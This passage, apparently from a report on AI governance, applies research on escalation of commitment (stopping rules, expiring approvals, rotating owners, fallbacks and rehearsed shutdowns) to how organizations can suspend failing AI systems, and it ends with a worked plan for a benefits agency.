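In 1997, Boulding and colleagues tested five procedures for helping managers drop new products that were failing, a study Pala and colleagues also summarize. The two that worked best were giving the later decision to someone else and having managers commit beforehand to a predetermined stopping rule. Better information did not help, because managers distorted it to justify going on. Managers who believed they could control the uncertainties also tended to persist.

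A rule that managers wrote for themselves was not among the most effective procedures. Perhaps people set themselves easy limits, or feel free to reinterpret limits they wrote. Similarly, in two experiments by Lee and others in 2024, people escalated most in pursuit of goals they had set themselves, less for goals someone had assigned to them, and least for goals they had inherited. These experiments tested goals rather than stopping rules, but they give a reason to let someone other than an AI system's owner write its stopping rules.

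Information may be more useful than Boulding and colleagues concluded. Pala and colleagues had students act as directors of a supermarket chain who supported a discount strategy, then told them it was failing. Students who got no help would still have invested an average of €624,000 out of a possible €1 million. The average was €489,000 for those who received a list of factors to monitor and €433,000 for those who received a diagram of how the factors affect one another. Only the diagram's effect was clearly significant, and the diagram and list did not differ significantly from each other. The case had no right answer, so a smaller investment was not necessarily a better decision.

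A milder rule can require a review instead of a stop. Doerflinger (2017), in *Planning to deliberate thoroughly*, found that people use new information better if they have made a plan of the form "if this happens, I will think it through". A hospital manager could plan to reconsider the triage software whenever a nurse reports that it invented a reading. But listing advantages and disadvantages did not help in Simonson and Staw's experiment, so a planned review seems a weak safeguard against a serious fault.

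Any limit will sometimes stop a system that was working well, and these false alarms may affect later decisions. *How decision failures shape escalation of commitment* (Nickel, Schuhmacher and Kuester, 2026) reports an experiment in which 126 managers judged an airbag sensor that had cost €15.68 million and was going to miss all three of the company's targets. Half read that they had earlier advised against launching a brake sensor and that a competitor had then succeeded with a similar one. The others read that they had supported the brake sensor and that it had failed. Those who had advised against the brake sensor were more inclined to continue with the airbag sensor, by about 1.2 points on an 11-point scale.

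The effect was fairly small, and the managers had only read about their mistake. Still, an organization that suspends an AI system and finds nothing wrong should expect more resistance to the next suspension. It could record the losses the suspension caused and what people knew when they ordered it, so that colleagues don't remember a sensible precaution as a blunder.

### Approvals that expire

An organization can approve an AI system for a year at a time, so that its use ends unless somebody renews the approval. Neglect should then lead to withdrawal instead of continued use. *When Action-Inaction Framing Leads to Higher Escalation of Commitment* (Feldman and Wong, 2018) gives a reason for caution.

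Participants read an adaptation of Arkes and Blumer's aircraft problem in which they had already spent half of a $10 million budget. In one version, the project would end unless they authorized more money. In the other, the company had already approved the whole budget, and the project would continue unless they ordered a stop. Participants then rated their willingness to continue from 0 to 100.

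Participants supported continuing more when the default was to stop. In the first experiment, with 82 students in Hong Kong, the average rating was 57 when continuing required action and 40 when stopping required action. In three further experiments, with students and with Americans recruited online, the gaps were smaller, at roughly 8 to 11 points. Across all four experiments, the difference was 0.37 standard deviations, a little less than the average sunk cost effect.

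Feldman and Wong argue that bad news makes people want to do something, so they favour whichever option looks like action. If keeping a failing system requires signing a renewal form, a manager can satisfy that urge by signing it.

Every participant in the experiments had to make a decision, so the results do not show that expiry dates are useless. Expiry dates are most useful when nobody decides, for example because a system's owner has left or a review keeps being postponed. They may therefore stop forgotten systems while slightly encouraging attentive managers to renew. Feldman and Wong also used the same scenario in every experiment, and they warn against drawing strong conclusions before others have tested real decisions.

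Organizations could reduce the risk by presenting both choices as actions. On the form, the manager could sign either an order to withdraw the system on a given date or an order to renew it, and give reasons for the choice. If nobody signs, the approval lapses. This design follows from the finding, but Feldman and Wong did not test it.

An expiry date also fails if the organization cannot work without the system, as the Post Office's repeated extensions of its Horizon contract show.

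### Changing who decides

The best field evidence for changing decision-makers comes from banks. When a borrower stops repaying, a bank's managers must decide how much to set aside for the expected loss and when to write the loan off. *Escalation at the credit window* (Staw, Barsade and Koput, 1997) followed 132 California banks for nine years. Turnover among senior managers predicted larger provisions for losses and more write-offs. The reverse was not true, so the banks do not seem to have replaced managers simply for admitting losses.

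New managers may have recognized losses that their predecessors had avoided acknowledging. They could also have exaggerated them, because a newcomer can blame the previous manager for bad loans and take credit for any that recover. A new head of claims at an insurer might be too quick to condemn an AI system for the same reason.

Hertzberg, Liberti and Paravisini (2008), in *Information and Incentives Inside the Firm*, studied a large bank in Argentina where loan officers rated each borrower's risk from 1, the safest, to 5. The bank's policy was to move borrowers to a different officer after about three years, which let the researchers see how officers behaved when a successor was likely to check their work soon.

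During the first two years, the officers' ratings grew more optimistic and less informative. At the end of the second year, borrowers rated 2 were no more likely to default than borrowers rated 1, after allowing for other banks' ratings. At the end of the third year, with a handover near, the difference was 28 percentage points. Computer ratings based on the same borrowers' accounts and repayment records showed no such pattern, so the borrowers had probably not changed.

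The improvement also appeared among officers who kept their borrowers after the third year. The prospect of a successor was enough to make them more honest. Ratings from outgoing and incoming officers predicted default equally well, so the newcomers at this bank do not seem to have invented bad news.

An organization could apply this to AI by giving each important system a named owner and changing the owner on a fixed date. The owner would know that a successor with no stake in the old reports would soon read them. However, a new owner would know less about the system. An AI model can change several times in three years, so an organization would probably need shorter terms than the bank's.

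Laboratory evidence on why a new decision-maker might help is mixed. *A Replication and Extension of Three Studies Investigating Escalation of Commitment* (2025) repeated Staw's investment task with 400 people. After bad results, those who had chosen the division themselves gave it an average of $8.4 million, compared with $7.0 million from those who had not. After good results, the averages were $11.5 million and $9.0 million. People gave more to their own choice in both cases, whereas Staw had found a large increase only after failure. In three experiments in *Exploring the determinants of reinvestment decisions*, which used a poker-based task and real money, people also reinvested more often when they were responsible for the earlier decision.

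People may keep funding their own choices simply because they like them better. *Preference-based escalation* (Schulz-Hardt, Thurow-Kröning and Frey, 2009) reports two experiments in which responsibility had no effect beyond this preference. Participants who had not made the first choice but agreed with it reinvested about as much as those who had made it. A hospital that replaces the champion of its triage software with another enthusiast should therefore expect little change.

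Loyalty can have the same effect. *Vicarious entrapment* reports three studies in which people who took the first decision-maker's perspective, or whose interests were tied to that person's, tended to justify the original decision and invest more. A deputy who has worked for the champion for years is therefore a poor choice of successor, even if they had no part in the purchase.

Dunegan, of Cleveland State University, tested separating first from later decisions in a working organization and found only conditional support for it. Schultze and Schulz-Hardt's 2022 replication, which had mixed results, also examined changes of responsibility. FORRT quotes them as finding no evidence of "temporal stability" in the first of their two experiments, which suggests that any benefit of a new decision-maker may fade. Newcomers who approve one repair then have a decision of their own to defend, so an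 organization may need to change the decision-maker more than once.

### Triggers that people avoid

A bank can also monitor its bankers more closely and intervene when a loan looks bad. *Banking on commitment* (McNamara, Moon and Bromiley, 2002) found that closer monitoring and new decision-makers both reduced escalation in commercial lending. But some bankers avoided lowering a borrower's rating when that would trigger intervention, and escalated their commitment to those borrowers.

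At the Argentine bank, an officer who downgraded a borrower in the third year went on to manage about 15% fewer firms. If a successor exposed the problem instead, the damage to the officer's career was two to four times as large. An officer who cares only about that damage is therefore better off reporting the problem if the chance of exposure is above 50% when exposure does twice the damage, or above 25% when it does four times the damage.

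If the bank doubled the penalty for reporting a problem and left the penalty for exposure unchanged, the officer would need a 50% chance of exposure to report the problem in the second case, and would never gain by reporting it in the first. Harsher penalties for reporting problems can therefore lead officers to report fewer of them.

The same could happen with AI. If a single report of wrongful rejections leads to an outside audit, a public statement and the permanent loss of the system, the head of the claims department has reason to record the rejections as claimants' mistakes, and the department may stop looking for wrongful rejections.

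An organization can make the first consequence mild, such as a short suspension or extra checks, and punish concealment more than the fault itself. It can also have another team check a random sample of decisions, so that the people affected by the measurement don't carry it out. Both ideas fit the bank evidence, but neither bank study tested them on an AI system. With a mild first step, an organization might also repeat it indefinitely and never reach the second.

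### Denver's baggage system

Measures aimed at the decision to stop do little for an organization that cannot work without the system. Denver, for example, planned to move luggage at its new international airport in small automated carts on tracks, and could not open the airport until the system worked. In tests, the system jammed and damaged bags. The city postponed the opening, planned for October 1993, several times, at a cost of around $1 million a day.

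In 1994 Mayor Wellington Webb brought in an outside consulting firm to assess the airport's automated baggage system. That August, he ordered a conventional backup with tugs and carts, which cost about $50 million. The airport opened in February 1995, 16 months late. The automated system handled only part of the luggage, and United Airlines, its last user, gave it up in 2005.

Ramiro Montealegre and Mark Keil, who studied the case, describe de-escalation there in four phases: recognizing the problem, re-examining the chosen course, searching for an alternative and carrying out an exit. Webb needed only a way to open the airport without the automated system, so he did not have to persuade everyone that it would never work. Engineers could continue working on it in the meantime. This probably made the decision easier for people who had supported the system.

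The backup cost about as much as 50 days of delay, so it was worth buying as soon as the city expected the automated system to delay the opening by more than that. The city ordered the backup nine months after the first missed opening date. An organization that arranges its fallback before adopting an AI system avoids paying for a delay on top of the fallback.

Denver is a single case, and the system there was not yet in daily use. The partial exit also left United with a reduced version of a troublesome system for ten years.

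### Fallbacks and rehearsals

The remaining measures make it easier to withdraw a system: a second supplier, an older version of the model, staff who still practise the work, and rehearsed shutdowns. An organization that pays for them gains the abandonment option described earlier. Researchers have compared stopping rules in experiments, but not these measures, so most of the evidence comes from cases already described, such as the State Department's switch to another model and the Finnish accounting firm's lost skills.

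Each measure can fail without warning. The second supplier's model may have the same fault, particularly if both companies trained on similar data. The developer may have retired the older version. Staff who practise only on easy cases will struggle with hard ones. A rehearsal can reveal these problems while the organization still has a working system to return to.

Some companies rehearse failures. For more than a decade, Netflix has run software that switches off its own servers at random during working hours, so that its engineers build services that survive the loss. But Netflix can replace a lost server with an identical one, while a hospital that loses its triage software has to have nurses do the triage instead.

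European banks must test their exit plans, but they generally do not publish the results. In 2024 the US cybersecurity agency, CISA, ran two exercises in which officials and companies talked through invented AI security incidents. It drew on these exercises for a guide to sharing information. Discussing an incident can show who would call whom, but not whether work would continue with the system off.

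Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026), in *AI Security Priorities*, asked more than 20 leaders and experts from industry, government and research to rank possible improvements in AI security. Incident-response frameworks and playbooks ranked third for cost-effectiveness. The ranking reflects expert opinion about work that still needs doing, not evidence that playbooks help. Two of the companies whose staff worked on the paper sell related services.

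A useful rehearsal would estimate the quantities in the threshold rule. If an organization switches a system off for a week and counts the cases its staff complete and the errors they make, it can estimate b, the system's monthly advantage over the fallback. The bills for overtime and reconnecting older software give a first estimate of S, the cost of switching. Both estimates will be too low if the rehearsal misses work that falls due only once a year, so the organization should include those tasks.

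### A benefits agency with a plan for stopping

Suppose a benefits agency receives 2,000 claims a week and uses an AI system to recommend whether to approve each one. The agency wants to be able to suspend the system within days if it starts recommending that valid claims be rejected.

Each week, a team from another department reassesses 200 claims that the AI system rejected, without seeing the system's reasons. If more than ten are valid, the agency stops acting on the system's rejections and the team checks another 200. If more than ten of those are also valid, the agency suspends the whole system.

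The second check greatly reduces false alarms. Suppose the agency accepts that 3% of the rejected claims are normally valid. A single sample would then exceed the limit by chance in about 4% of weeks, or about twice a year. Two samples in a row would exceed it only about once in 12 years. If a fault raised the share to 8%, there would be an 87% chance that both samples exceeded the limit in the first week. The mild first step also gives staff less reason to hide a bad result.

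The head of quality control must order the suspension when the second check fails. She had no part in buying the system and has never worked for the person who did. She can also suspend the system earlier on her own judgement, and a deputy can do so when she is away. A new person takes over the post every two years, on a date everyone knows.

The agency's own caseworkers are the fallback. They decide some claims by hand every week, and once a year the agency rehearses a shutdown by turning the system off for a full week that includes the monthly payments. In the last rehearsal, the caseworkers completed 1,400 claims. At that rate, a four-week suspension would leave a backlog of 2,400. If the agency can decide 2,600 claims a week once the system is back, it would clear that backlog in four weeks. If the caseworkers had completed only 600, the backlog would reach 5,600, and the agency would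 need more staff before it could rely on them.

Approval for the system expires after 12 months, shortly before the agency's deadline for giving notice to the supplier. After reading the results of the weekly checks and the rehearsal, the agency's director must sign an order to renew or withdraw the system. If the director signs no order, the caseworkers take over on the expiry date.

| Part of the plan | Closest evidence | How direct it is |
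|---|---|---|
| Trigger fixed in advance | Experiments with targets and stopping rules | Direct test of the measure, but on invented projects |
| Mild first step | Bankers who avoided downgrading borrowers | Analogy with lending |
| Named person who did not choose the system | Bank turnover, and mixed experiments | Direct for bad loans, analogy for AI |
| Regular change of that person | Loan officers in Argentina | Direct for honest reporting, analogy for AI |
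| Caseworkers as a fallback | Denver, the Finnish firm and sudden removals of AI | Case evidence, some of it about AI |
| Yearly rehearsal | Netflix's practice of switching off servers | Analogy with no measured benefit |
| Expiry with a choice of two orders | Feldman and Wong's experiments | Indirect, because they tested the framing of a forced choice |

An agency with many offices could test the plan itself by introducing it in a randomly chosen half of them. It could then add the same harmless fault to a set of practice claims in every office and count the days until each office suspends the system.
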